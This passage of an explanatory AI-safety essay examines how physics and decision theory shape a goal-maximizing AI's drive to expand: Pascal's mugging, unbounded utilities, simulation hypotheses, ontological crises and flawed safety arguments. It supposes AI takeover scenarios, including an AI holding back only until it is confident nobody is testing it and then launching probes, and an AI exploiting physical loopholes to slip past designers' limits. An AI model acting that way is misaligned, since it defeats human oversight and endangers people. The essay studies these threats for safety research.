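The second term is larger once pN exceeds about 1. For an agent that is 99.9 per cent sure, p is 0.001, so the two cases are about equal when N is 1,000. If N is a million, the unlikely case is worth a thousand times as much as the likely one. If N is infinite, the unlikely case is worth more for any p above zero.

The possibility of a larger prize affects the agent's plans only if the agent can improve its chances of getting it. Suppose the prize is worth N times as much as the reachable galaxies, and the agent could use 1 per cent of those galaxies for research that raises its chance of getting the prize by q. The research is worthwhile whenever qN is more than 0.01. If N is a trillion, q only has to be more than 1 in 100 trillion.

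An agent that thought resources might be unlimited would care less about territory and more about physics. It could still have a reason to expand, because large experiments need resources. The Large Hadron Collider is a ring 27 kilometres long that can collide protons at about 14,000 GeV (a unit of energy used in particle physics). Some ideas for making a new universe involve energies of around 10¹⁴ GeV. A ring that reached that energy with the same magnets would be about 200 times as long as Earth's orbit. A better design might be far smaller, but an agent that hadn't found one yet could have a use for a whole planet's worth of material.

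The agent might also want answers quickly, because somebody could switch it off before it finds them, or because a loophole might require matter that will soon be out of reach. Launching probes takes so little energy that the agent could claim the galaxies while it continues its research, and decide later whether to use them for paperclips or more research.

### Which loopholes have physicists discussed?

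*From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018) describes how a region of space might separate from our universe and grow into a new one. From outside, this *baby universe* would look like a miniature black hole. It would start as a bubble of *false vacuum*, a state in which empty space holds a great deal of energy. A large enough bubble would expand exponentially, creating its own space instead of using ours.

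*Solitons as Key Parts to Produce a Universe in the Laboratory* suggests the bubble might need only about 10 kilograms of matter, which contains as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in eight seconds. The difficulty is compressing the matter. At the energy scale used in the paper, the false vacuum would be roughly 10⁵⁹ times as dense as an atomic nucleus.

The physicists Edward Farhi and Alan Guth identified a deeper obstacle. *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?* explains that a bubble big enough to inflate has to begin from a singularity, where known physics breaks down, and that a bubble without one is too small to expand. A small bubble might become a large one by quantum tunnelling, but it would almost certainly collapse first. *Dynamics and instability of false vacuum bubbles* gives reasons to doubt that such tunnelling can happen at all. *Hard Art of the Universe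 Creation* suggests more optimistically that quantum effects could produce a large enough region, though probably not easily.

Success might be dangerous. *The universe out of a breathing bubble* (2008) models a bubble that pulsates until it loses enough mass to inflate. Depending on its surface properties, it then either becomes a separate universe or "eats up" the one around it.

A separate universe would be useful only for some goals. The agent could never visit it or hear from it, so it would be worthless to an agent that needs results in its own universe. An agent that wants paperclips to exist anywhere would have to set the new universe's initial conditions so that paperclips eventually formed there, and nobody knows how to do that. But an agent that wanted more stars or more living things might be satisfied with any universe that had laws like ours.

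Wormholes, which are tunnels between distant regions of spacetime, would be more useful to a paperclip maker because its probes could travel through them to galaxies beyond the event horizon. Einstein's equations allow such tunnels because they describe how spacetime curves at each point but not how distant regions connect. Ansoldi and colleagues point out that there is evidence for black holes but none for wormholes.

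A third possibility is a *supertask*, an infinite number of steps completed in a finite time. In some solutions to Einstein's equations, a computer could run forever along one path through spacetime while an observer on another path receives all its results within a finite time. The computer would still need an endless supply of energy and memory.

In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) review several ways the future could be infinite and conclude that none is established physics. They think the most plausible is random fluctuation, which might keep producing brains and even galaxies long after heat death. That possibility gives an agent no reason to favor any particular action, because it can't predict how its actions would affect the fluctuations.

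### Pascal's mugging

Even if all these ideas are very unlikely, a linear agent can't dismiss them for that reason alone. It should favour the hypothesis with the largest product of probability and payoff, which may be far less plausible than any of these ideas.

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the problem with a story in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill more people than ordinary notation can express. Even a much smaller, related number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7.6 trillion threes.

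Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that follows *Solomonoff induction*, a formal version of the principle that simpler explanations are more likely. The AI treats each hypothesis as a computer program and halves its probability for each extra bit. But a very short program can describe a gigantic number. Adding a few symbols might make a threat a thousand times less likely while multiplying the number of victims by far more than a thousand.

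The risks of paying the stranger and of refusing might cancel out, since paying could conceivably cause as many deaths as refusing. Yudkowsky replies that they would have to cancel exactly. If one outcome is even slightly more likely than the other, the difference in probability multiplied by the number of lives would determine what the AI does.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns this into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Blaise Pascal a deal for his wallet. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he puts the chance that the mugger can and will repay him by magic at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, against the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet. Bostrom keeps every number finite to show that the problem doesn't come from the mathematics of infinity.

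A linear AI would be vulnerable in the same way to anyone whose theory of physics was extravagant enough. People might even hope to control it this way, but their theory would have to compete with every other hypothesis the AI could think of.

### A sum with no answer

For some agents, the expected utility calculation doesn't produce an answer. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that gives some probability to every environment a computer program could generate. The agent's utility depends on what it perceives and has no upper limit.

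To see why the sum fails, suppose we list every possible program and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. No computer can calculate B, and B repeatedly overtakes every function that a computer can calculate. De Blanc constructs a series of environments whose utility grows as fast as B. Their probabilities shrink, but he assumes they stay above a lower bound that a computer can calculate, so they can't shrink fast enough to offset the growth in utility. Infinitely many of the environments therefore each add at least 1 to the expected utility, and the total never settles on a finite number.

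If the agent's utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every plan is undefined. The agent then cannot rank conquering a galaxy against doing nothing.

De Blanc lists four ways out:

- use a goal that doesn't depend only on perceptions, which might or might not help
- use a utility function that no computer can calculate
- consider fewer hypotheses
- put a ceiling on utility, which he calls perhaps the simplest approach

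The earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) similarly proves that a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities only if it is bounded.

An agent may have no best plan even when its goal has a ceiling on value. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis, and describes a goal for which the agent should act eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. For an example with a ceiling, suppose that starting production at step t is worth 1 − 1/t and never starting is worth nothing. An agent with endless resources could put off making its first paperclip forever.

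A real machine could not compute de Blanc's sum. It would have to leave out most hypotheses, and its plans might then depend on which ones it happened to leave out.

### Reckless or timid?

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the problem doesn't depend on expected utility. In its example, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he then offers a hundred years with a probability another 0.1 per cent lower. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

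You can avoid this in two ways while still holding that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. You can be *timid*, and at some point refuse any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or you can be *reckless*, and accept that an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough prize is better than any certain good.

A linear agent is reckless. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that an infinite payoff is impossible. They could build a magnificent utopia or keep looking for a way to get the infinite payoff. If they are reckless, they will probably put almost everything into the search. Each failure makes them more certain that it is hopeless, but they continue because they never become completely certain. A paperclip maker in their position might fill billions of galaxies with laboratories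 and make hardly any paperclips.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that we should accept conclusions like this about moral value. Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two charities. The first will certainly save one person from malaria with $2,000. The second researches computers made of positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future, in the hope of running infinitely many happy lives on them. Wilkinson believes the second is better even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. He acknowledges Anders Sandberg's argument that our universe probably has the wrong structure for both Dyson's plan and Tipler's, but his own argument requires only that the probability of success be above zero.

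He thinks we should put little trust in our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance.

His stronger argument is that if we avoid recklessness by saying that extra value counts for less as the total rises, what we should do today could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. This is because life in ancient Egypt affects how much value the world already contains. Beckstead and Thomas make the same objection using distant galaxies as the example.

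These are good reasons to doubt that timidity is the right approach to morality. They are much less useful for predicting what an AI would do, because an AI with a bounded goal isn't making a mistake about the value of paperclips. Wilkinson himself says it can be reasonable to value your hundredth apple less than your first. But his arguments suggest that a reckless AI might not change its mind if it thought harder.

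### What the repairs would do to the drive to expand

Anyone designing an AI to resist these long shots would have several options:

| Repair | Effect on the drive to expand | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on the goal | Limits what any loophole could be worth | Choices may depend on places the agent can't affect |
| Ignoring chances below a threshold | Removes the least likely loopholes but not ordinary expansion | Many small dangers can add up to a large one |
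| Making hypotheses less likely the more computing they need | Large payoffs become improbable | The agent may doubt that distant galaxies are real |
| Giving some hypotheses a probability of zero | Removes those loopholes completely | The agent can never learn that it was wrong |

How much a ceiling on value helps depends on how many resources it takes to approach it. With the value function 1 − e^(−R/k), an agent that holds 5k of resources can gain at most 0.0067 from acquiring more. A 0.1 per cent chance of unlimited resources is worth less than 0.000007 to it, so it would accept very little risk to pursue that chance. If k is instead ten times the resources in the reachable universe, gathering everything within reach is worth only about 0.095. Unlimited resources would then be worth about ten times as much, and they would dominate the agent's plans if it thought the chance of their being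 available was more than about one in ten.

A bounded agent can also become preoccupied with a different kind of unlikely possibility. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was good, the world's value is already close to its maximum, and helping everyone alive today adds almost nothing. It may therefore be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the past was terrible. The AI that keeps rechecking its 32 paperclips has the same problem.

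The ceiling on value must also apply to the agent's whole goal. Beckstead and Thomas show that if an agent is unsure which theory of value is right and takes a weighted average of them, a single unbounded theory makes the average unbounded, however small its weight. An AI that averaged over what its designers might value could become reckless in this way.

Ignoring small probabilities is of limited use here, because 0.1 per cent isn't very small. An agent that ignored it would also have to ignore many risks that people sensibly insure against. With a lower threshold, such as one in 100,000, the result depends on how the agent describes the possibilities. It would take a 0.1 per cent chance of "some loophole" seriously, but might ignore the same chance if it were divided among a thousand specific loopholes at one in a million each.

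Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, where the agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and uses the extreme ends only to break ties. The agent then can't dismiss a chance by splitting it into smaller ones. But with a threshold of 0.00001, it would still choose a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize over any certain good.

The simpler version could also make an expanding agent careless. If a million independent faults each have a one in a million chance of destroying its home, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. An agent that applied the simpler version to each fault separately would ignore them all.

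### If the universe is already infinite

An agent might believe that the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many paperclips. Adding a few galaxies full of them would then leave the total unchanged. Bostrom calls this problem *infinitarian paralysis*. The short LessWrong article *infinities in ethics* gives the example that an infinite universe will contain infinitely many whales whether or not you save ours.

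An AI could reasonably believe that the universe is infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson say that this follows from inflation, an influential though disputed theory of the early universe. If a linear AI compared totals, this belief would remove its reason to expand, but also its reason to do anything else, including leaving people alone.

The standard repair is to compare two plans place by place and add up only the differences:

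| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Every other place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips under plan A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paperclips under plan B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so plan A is better. Tarsney and Wilkinson find that nearly every proposal for ranking infinite worlds agrees with this rule, and they extend it to uncertain outcomes. Under this rule, a paperclip maker has the same reason to expand as it would in a finite universe.

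The rule stops working when a choice affects infinitely many places for better and infinitely many for worse, because the total can depend on how the effects are grouped. For example, the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … gives 0 if you pair the terms from the start and 1 if you leave the first term unpaired and pair the rest. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept that some options may not be comparable. The essay *On infinite ethics* says that the proposals tend to leave many choices unranked or to conflict with attractive principles.

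Where the rule does give an answer, it can make the agent obsessed with infinite payoffs. Suppose one plan has a 50 per cent chance of creating infinitely many paperclips and another has a 51 per cent chance. Under the rule, the second plan is better, and no finite number of extra paperclips from the first could make up the difference. The rule therefore restores the agent's reason to act, but it also gives the agent a reason to put baby universes ahead of every galaxy it could reach.

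Designers could instead have the agent count only what it causes, or discount results that are far away. A steep enough discount makes the total finite but conflicts with the idea that a paperclip, or a person, matters equally everywhere. An AI trained to produce more of something would more naturally consider what its own actions change than the total for the universe, so infinitarian paralysis is a poor reason to expect restraint.

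### If the agent might be in a simulation

Bostrom's 2012 paper mentions that an agent could also change its plans if it believes its world may be a computer simulation. The simulators might switch the agent off for expanding or reward it for holding back.

A small suspicion that it is in a simulation could be enough to stop a bounded agent from expanding. Suppose the agent has already achieved 99.9 per cent of its maximum value and could get the rest by expanding, but would lose everything if it expanded in a simulation. It should not expand if it thinks there is more than a 0.1 per cent chance that it is in one.

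A linear agent needs a much larger incentive to hold back. If its simulators would give it one galaxy for holding back, and expanding in the real world would give it 4 billion, it should hold back only if it thinks it is more than 4 billion times as likely to be in a simulation as in the real world.

The calculation changes if the simulation is a test and the simulators will release the AI into the real universe if it passes. The reward for restraint is then everything the AI could gather outside. Waiting a thousand years would reduce the resources it could reach by only about 2 parts in 10 million. If the test would finish within that time, the AI would do better to wait even if it saw only a 1 in 5 million chance that it was being tested. It would wait only until it was sufficiently confident that nobody was still testing it, and then launch its probes.

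How the agent should act also depends on who it thinks is running the simulation. Developers testing an AI would probably want restraint, but historians might want to see what a real AI would have done, and others might reward the boldest expansion. Yudkowsky mentions a similar reply to Pascal's original wager, which is that for every god who rewards belief, we can imagine one who admits only atheists to heaven. Developers are perhaps the most credible candidates, since they already test AI systems in artificial environments.

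A simulation might also contain much less than it seems to. Yudkowsky asks whether an agent that favours hypotheses needing little computation should conclude that the galaxies are "tiny lights on a painted backdrop". If so, there would be nothing to collect. But a linear agent that considered this 50 per cent likely would still launch its probes, because it would only halve its estimate of what they would gain.

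The simulators' world might also contain far more matter and energy than the simulated one. This gives a linear agent another small chance of vast resources, which it might pursue by trying to influence the simulators instead of travelling.

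## What happens to a goal when the agent's physics changes?

A new theory of physics can change what an agent's goal refers to, as well as how much the agent could gain by expanding. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and properties in its model of the world. If its goal concerns atoms and it switches to a theory without atoms, the goal may no longer determine which outcomes it should prefer. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an *ontological crisis*.

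### The diamond maximizer

The usual example is a machine that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, uses diamond because the amount of it seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The goal has to refer to the world itself, because a machine whose goal was only to see diamonds could put pictures of them in front of its camera.

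Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them, so they let the machine consider only hypotheses in which everything consists of indivisible atoms. When the machine sees evidence of quantum physics, its best explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the machine's camera shows. The machine then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside that computer, though the article says it isn't obvious what actions it would take.

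Letting the machine believe in quantum physics wouldn't be enough. If its goal gives the same value to every universe without indivisible carbon, nothing it does in those universes matters to it, so they don't affect its choices. It would act as if carbon were certain to be indivisible, even if it thought the chance of that was one in a trillion.

A person would simply conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. *Ontology identification* calls this step *utility rebinding* and says nobody has a formula for it. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* does the step by hand, counting any nucleus with six protons as carbon, however many neutrons it has. It then adds up the time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, measured by a clock travelling with each atom. But programmers can write such a definition only if they already know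 the better theory.

The phrase "however many neutrons" also counts carbon-14 as carbon, a choice that physics can't settle. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, so a programmer could reasonably include it or leave it out. The article compares this choice with deciding how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some human mental abilities but not others. The machine could ask its programmers whether to include carbon-14, but if its goal identifies programmers as things made of indivisible atoms, it may not be able to find any.

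### De Blanc's map between two theories

De Blanc proposes a way to translate goals automatically from an old theory to a new one. He treats each theory as a machine with a finite number of hidden states. Each time the agent acts, the machine moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state.

A map φ gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state it might correspond to. The translated utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

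U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), summed over the old states o

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map ψ that goes from old states to new ones. The agent can then predict the result of an action in two ways. It can use the new theory directly, or it can translate its situation into the old theory, predict there, and translate the result back. The best maps make the two predictions agree as closely as possible, and do the same when the theories swap roles. They also make the sensor readings match. If Tˣ holds a theory's predictions for action x and A holds its sensor readings, with 0 for old and 1 for new, the maps minimize

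Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where the sums run over all actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and infinite when the second rules out something the first allows. (The printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit de Blanc's description in words.)

Suppose an agent wants a full battery. In its old theory, a battery is either empty or full. Charging always fills it, draining always empties it, and the gauge reads "low" when it is empty and "high" when it is full. The new theory adds a half-full state. Each charge or drain now moves the battery one step, and the gauge of a half-full battery reads "high" half the time.

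| New state | Chance it corresponds to old "empty" | Chance it corresponds to old "full" | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-full | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Full | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Treating "half-full" as "full" would predict a gauge that never reads "low", so the mismatch would be infinite. An even split fits best because the example is symmetrical. When the old states are mapped to the new ones, "full" becomes about 66 per cent "full" and 34 per cent "half-full", because charging in the new theory leads to a full battery from two of the three starting states and a half-full one from the third.

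The agent now values a half-full battery exactly as much as a 50% chance of a full one and a 50% chance of an empty one, although nobody decided that it should. If the battery powers a probe's brakes, and the brakes work only on a full charge, a half-full battery should be worth nothing. The method compares how states behave, without using any information about why anyone valued them.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor and discovers that the corridor has five positions instead of four. His program found several different solutions, and the best of ten runs correctly sent the agent to the right-hand end. The middle position translated less clearly. If we translate it into the old theory and back, only 28 per cent of the probability returns to it, which would matter to an agent that wanted to stand there.

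He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and it doesn't cover continuous models or theories with time steps of different lengths. Because it deliberately ignores how people label the states, it could confuse a diamond with a fake if the agent's sensors can't tell them apart.

The method would also cap how much the agent could gain by expanding. Each translated utility is an average of old ones, so no new state can be worth more than the best old state. Suppose the best state in the old theory was diamond throughout 20 billion galaxies, and a discovery put a trillion times as much matter within reach. Although the agent's goal had been linear before the discovery, it would now gain nothing by going beyond the old maximum.

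### Limits written in physical terms

Other translations would leave a diamond maximizer with the same reason to expand. More matter makes more diamond, whether or not carbon-14 counts. Restrictions on expansion are more fragile, because they depend on exactly where a line falls, and a new theory may move the line or offer several places to draw it. Discoveries that physicists have already made would be enough to cause trouble for designers who didn't know about them:

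| Restriction | Discovery | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down after 100 years | Moving clocks run slow | By its own clock, the agent could make Heyl's round trip, which takes 36 billion years at home |
| Use no more than 10¹⁵ joules | Mass is a form of energy | If holding energy counts as using it, 11 grams of matter reaches the limit |
| Occupy no more than a cubic kilometre | Moving objects shorten in the direction of travel | Measured from home, a fleet at 99 per cent of light speed takes up a seventh of its normal volume |

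A rule can also stop working even though its meaning hasn't changed. Suppose designers tell an agent never to send anything outside a certain sphere. In the flat space of older physics, a sphere of a given size contains a fixed volume, so the rule limits how much the agent can take. In general relativity, space can curve, so a small boundary can enclose an enormous region. An agent that learned to make a baby universe inside the sphere could create any amount of new space without sending anything across the boundary.

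The designers could have limited total volume instead, which would rule out the baby universe. But the two rules are equivalent in flat space, so the designers had no reason to think about the difference. Under de Blanc's map, the new space might count as partly inside and partly outside, and a strict rule doesn't cover something that is half outside. If the designers had used a penalty instead, the agent might apply only half of it.

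By contrast, a rule against warming Earth's surface by more than one degree would have survived the same discoveries. People used thermometers before they knew what heat was, and the same days still counted as hot after physicists explained temperature by the motion of classical atoms and then by quantum mechanics. De Blanc uses temperature as an example of a crisis because an agent that defines it by the motion of atoms needs a new definition when its physics no longer treats atoms as basic. The rule survives if the agent ties it to whatever makes thermometers, melting ice and expanding metal agree. But it would restrain the agent only on Earth, and the agent could still take the rest of the galaxy.

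### Which concepts are sure to translate?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept like temperature must carry over. They imagine two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different concepts. One agent's concept is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- Once you know it, neither part tells you anything more about the other.
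- You can work it out from either part alone.

In a container of gas that has settled down, you can work out the temperature from any small region. Once you know the temperature, studying the molecules in one region doesn't help you predict those in a distant one. Temperature therefore meets both conditions, at least approximately.

The proof is short. Suppose the second agent's concepts also account for everything that connects the two parts. Whatever those concepts are, they must then contain anything you can learn from either part alone, so the second agent can work out the temperature from them. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee.

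Approximate versions of the theorem also hold. Suppose you flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. You can nearly always tell from the second batch which side came up more often in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias will be uncertain about which side that was by at most about 0.12 bits.

The guarantee requires the old and new theories to agree about the two parts of the world. But new physics matters to an expanding agent mainly where the theories disagree, such as inside a baby universe, so the guarantee helps least in the cases where designers most need it. Natural latents also don't always exist. Diamond may come close to being one, since one piece of a crystal shows how the rest is arranged, but that piece doesn't show which of the other atoms are carbon-14.

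Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, also from 2025, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. According to *Elementary Condensation*, any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it. *Condensation and Relevance* notes that this requires some further assumptions. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

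### Valuing computations instead of matter

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* instead describes an agent that values the computations the universe carries out, not its physical states. Two theories might describe matter in completely different terms and still both imply that the universe runs a certain program. Kosoy also explains the approach in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

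Each of the agent's hypotheses links possible physical states to the results of programs. The agent then uses a calculation called the *bridge transform* to work out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if a different result from that program would have meant a different physical state. To define diamond, designers choose a theory in which the word has a clear meaning, such as classical chemistry, and write a program that simulates it. The agent counts the diamond in a simulated history if the universe carries out the computations that make up that history. Kosoy and Appel don't yet know how to do this when the chosen theory involves chance.

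They reject direct maps from physics to the things an agent values, because such maps make some bizarre hypotheses too simple. Once an agent has a rule for finding paperclips in its physics, it takes few extra words to say that a constant of nature will double if all the paperclips are red. An agent that favours simple hypotheses would consider that hypothesis too likely.

But the theory strangely implies that running more computations can never make things worse. The destruction of everything is then always the worst outcome, although people can easily imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. This also seems to rule out some limits on expansion. A goal could still have a ceiling beyond which extra computations add nothing, but it couldn't penalize the agent for running too many. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called this implication the strongest objection to it. She had found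 no new problems but had made little progress on the open ones.

### Do human-like concepts carry over?

People seem to cope with new physics easily. Students who learn quantum mechanics don't stop caring about their friends. Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, thinks this is because we keep our everyday picture of ourselves, other people and objects, and use the new physics only for particular problems. We never really translate our values into the new physics, so we don't have to say which movements of particles count as pain.

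Dai doubts that this will keep working if minds can merge or make huge numbers of copies of themselves, and suggests that there may be no principled way to translate our values. A commenter replied that our values already concern the real world, because the world determines our mental picture of it and the picture determines what we prefer. That gives an answer wherever our everyday picture still works, but the picture might fail in Dai's examples.

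He also describes a robot that collects loose change and crashes when a prankster replaces its model of household objects with particle physics. A crash like that would end an AI's expansion. But if the change disabled only the robot's restrictions, it would keep collecting without them. The LessWrong page *Ontological crisis* warns that such changes could go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

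An AI that learned its concepts from examples, as people do, might avoid the crisis in the same way. *Ontology identification* expects any realistic agent to have a multi-level map of the world, so that it can think about wings when designing aircraft and nuclei when designing reactors. A new theory of nuclei could then leave its concept of diamond unchanged. But the article says nobody has a theory of how to reason with such maps. It also expects problems long before the agent discovers new physics, because the agent might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds and lose the link to its goal.

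There is some evidence that different minds learn similar concepts. The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in more similar ways, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the apparent similarity came from how it was measured. Larger networks score higher on some measures even when they have nothing in common, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. After correcting for both, they found that the networks still matched on which items are nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

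*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers linked all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of connections, and the links were increasingly the same in more capable networks. When the lengths of the links also had to match, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened. So networks may all represent diamond as more like graphite than like glass, but differ in how much more. That is encouraging for clear cases of diamond, but less so for a restriction that depends on exactly where a category ends.

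These networks also learned from a world that people had already described using today's physics. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the claim that networks share a structure from the claims that this structure is accurate and that it captures the fundamental level of reality. Networks could share a structure and still all need to revise the same concept after a discovery. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that many cultures independently arrived at something like the concept of water, but that the more abstract concepts used in research have repeatedly changed their boundaries and sometimes become different concepts. A designer would probably limit an AI's expansion using "volume" and "energy", which are abstract concepts of this kind.

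## Do safety arguments that rest on current physics hold?

A discovery in physics can undermine an argument that an AI is safe, even if the AI's goal keeps its meaning. Suppose someone calculates from known physics that an AI has a one in a billion chance of expanding with catastrophic results. That figure holds only if the argument contains no serious mistake, and the chance of such a mistake may be much higher than one in a billion.

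### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that chance. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10⁻⁹ if the argument is sound and 10⁻² if it is flawed, and the chance that it is flawed is 10⁻³. The possibility of a flaw then adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ to the risk, making the total about 10,000 times the original figure. Refining the original calculation would change almost nothing, because nearly all the risk comes from that possibility.

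The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if papers in every journal were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat through rock to put Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years. He was wrong partly because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

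Physicists faced a similar question to the one about AI before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State. An influential analysis put the risk of the collider turning Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis treated Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe Earth if it had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider was switched on.

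Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this way of thinking forbids everything. No argument can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but they reply that nobody can suggest how it would, so holding on to the pencil seems equally dangerous. An AI, by contrast, could plausibly destroy the world because it has a use for the matter we live on. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the same objection by pointing out that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are very far from tiny. The formula therefore matters most when somebody claims that physics makes the risk close to zero.

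### Would limits make expansion pointless?

The speed of light, the cosmic horizon and heat death limit what an AI could achieve, but they still leave about 20 billion galaxies within reach. An AI with a linear goal would therefore still have reason to expand, so the argument that these limits would make expansion not worth the bother fails for such an AI, even if all the physics is right. An AI with a low enough ceiling on its goal may have no use for those galaxies, but then its goal restrains it, rather than the physical limits.

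Physics restrains a few agents, such as the one-kilowatt machine that needs only seven tonnes of matter to last until a collapse in 20 billion years. Designers who expected that collapse might conclude that an AI whose only goal was to keep such a machine running would not expand.

The conclusion would depend on one reading of disputed evidence about dark energy, and the AI would also have to be almost certain of that reading. If the universe doesn't end, the matter of a single star could run the machine for about 6 × 10³⁶ years. Even a 1 per cent chance of that is worth far more to this AI than a guaranteed 20 billion years, so it has a reason to take the star.

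### Would an AI spare Earth because space is rich?

A more popular argument is that an AI with the whole Solar System to use would leave Earth alone. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose very little by letting that light through.

This figure is correct, and no discovery in physics is likely to change it. But it doesn't give the AI a reason to accept the loss. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault. Arnault would hardly miss $77, which is the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune, but he won't send it to you unless he wants to. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people to live, the Solar System wouldn't need to be large. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

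Trade might give the AI a reason to keep humans alive, since economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trading even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that this result assumes both countries go on existing. People kept horses while horses were useful, and sent many of them to the glue factory when cars replaced them.

Resources in space are also less conveniently located than the argument suggests. *On eating the sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. An AI looking for matter away from Earth would therefore start with the Sun, which we need to survive.

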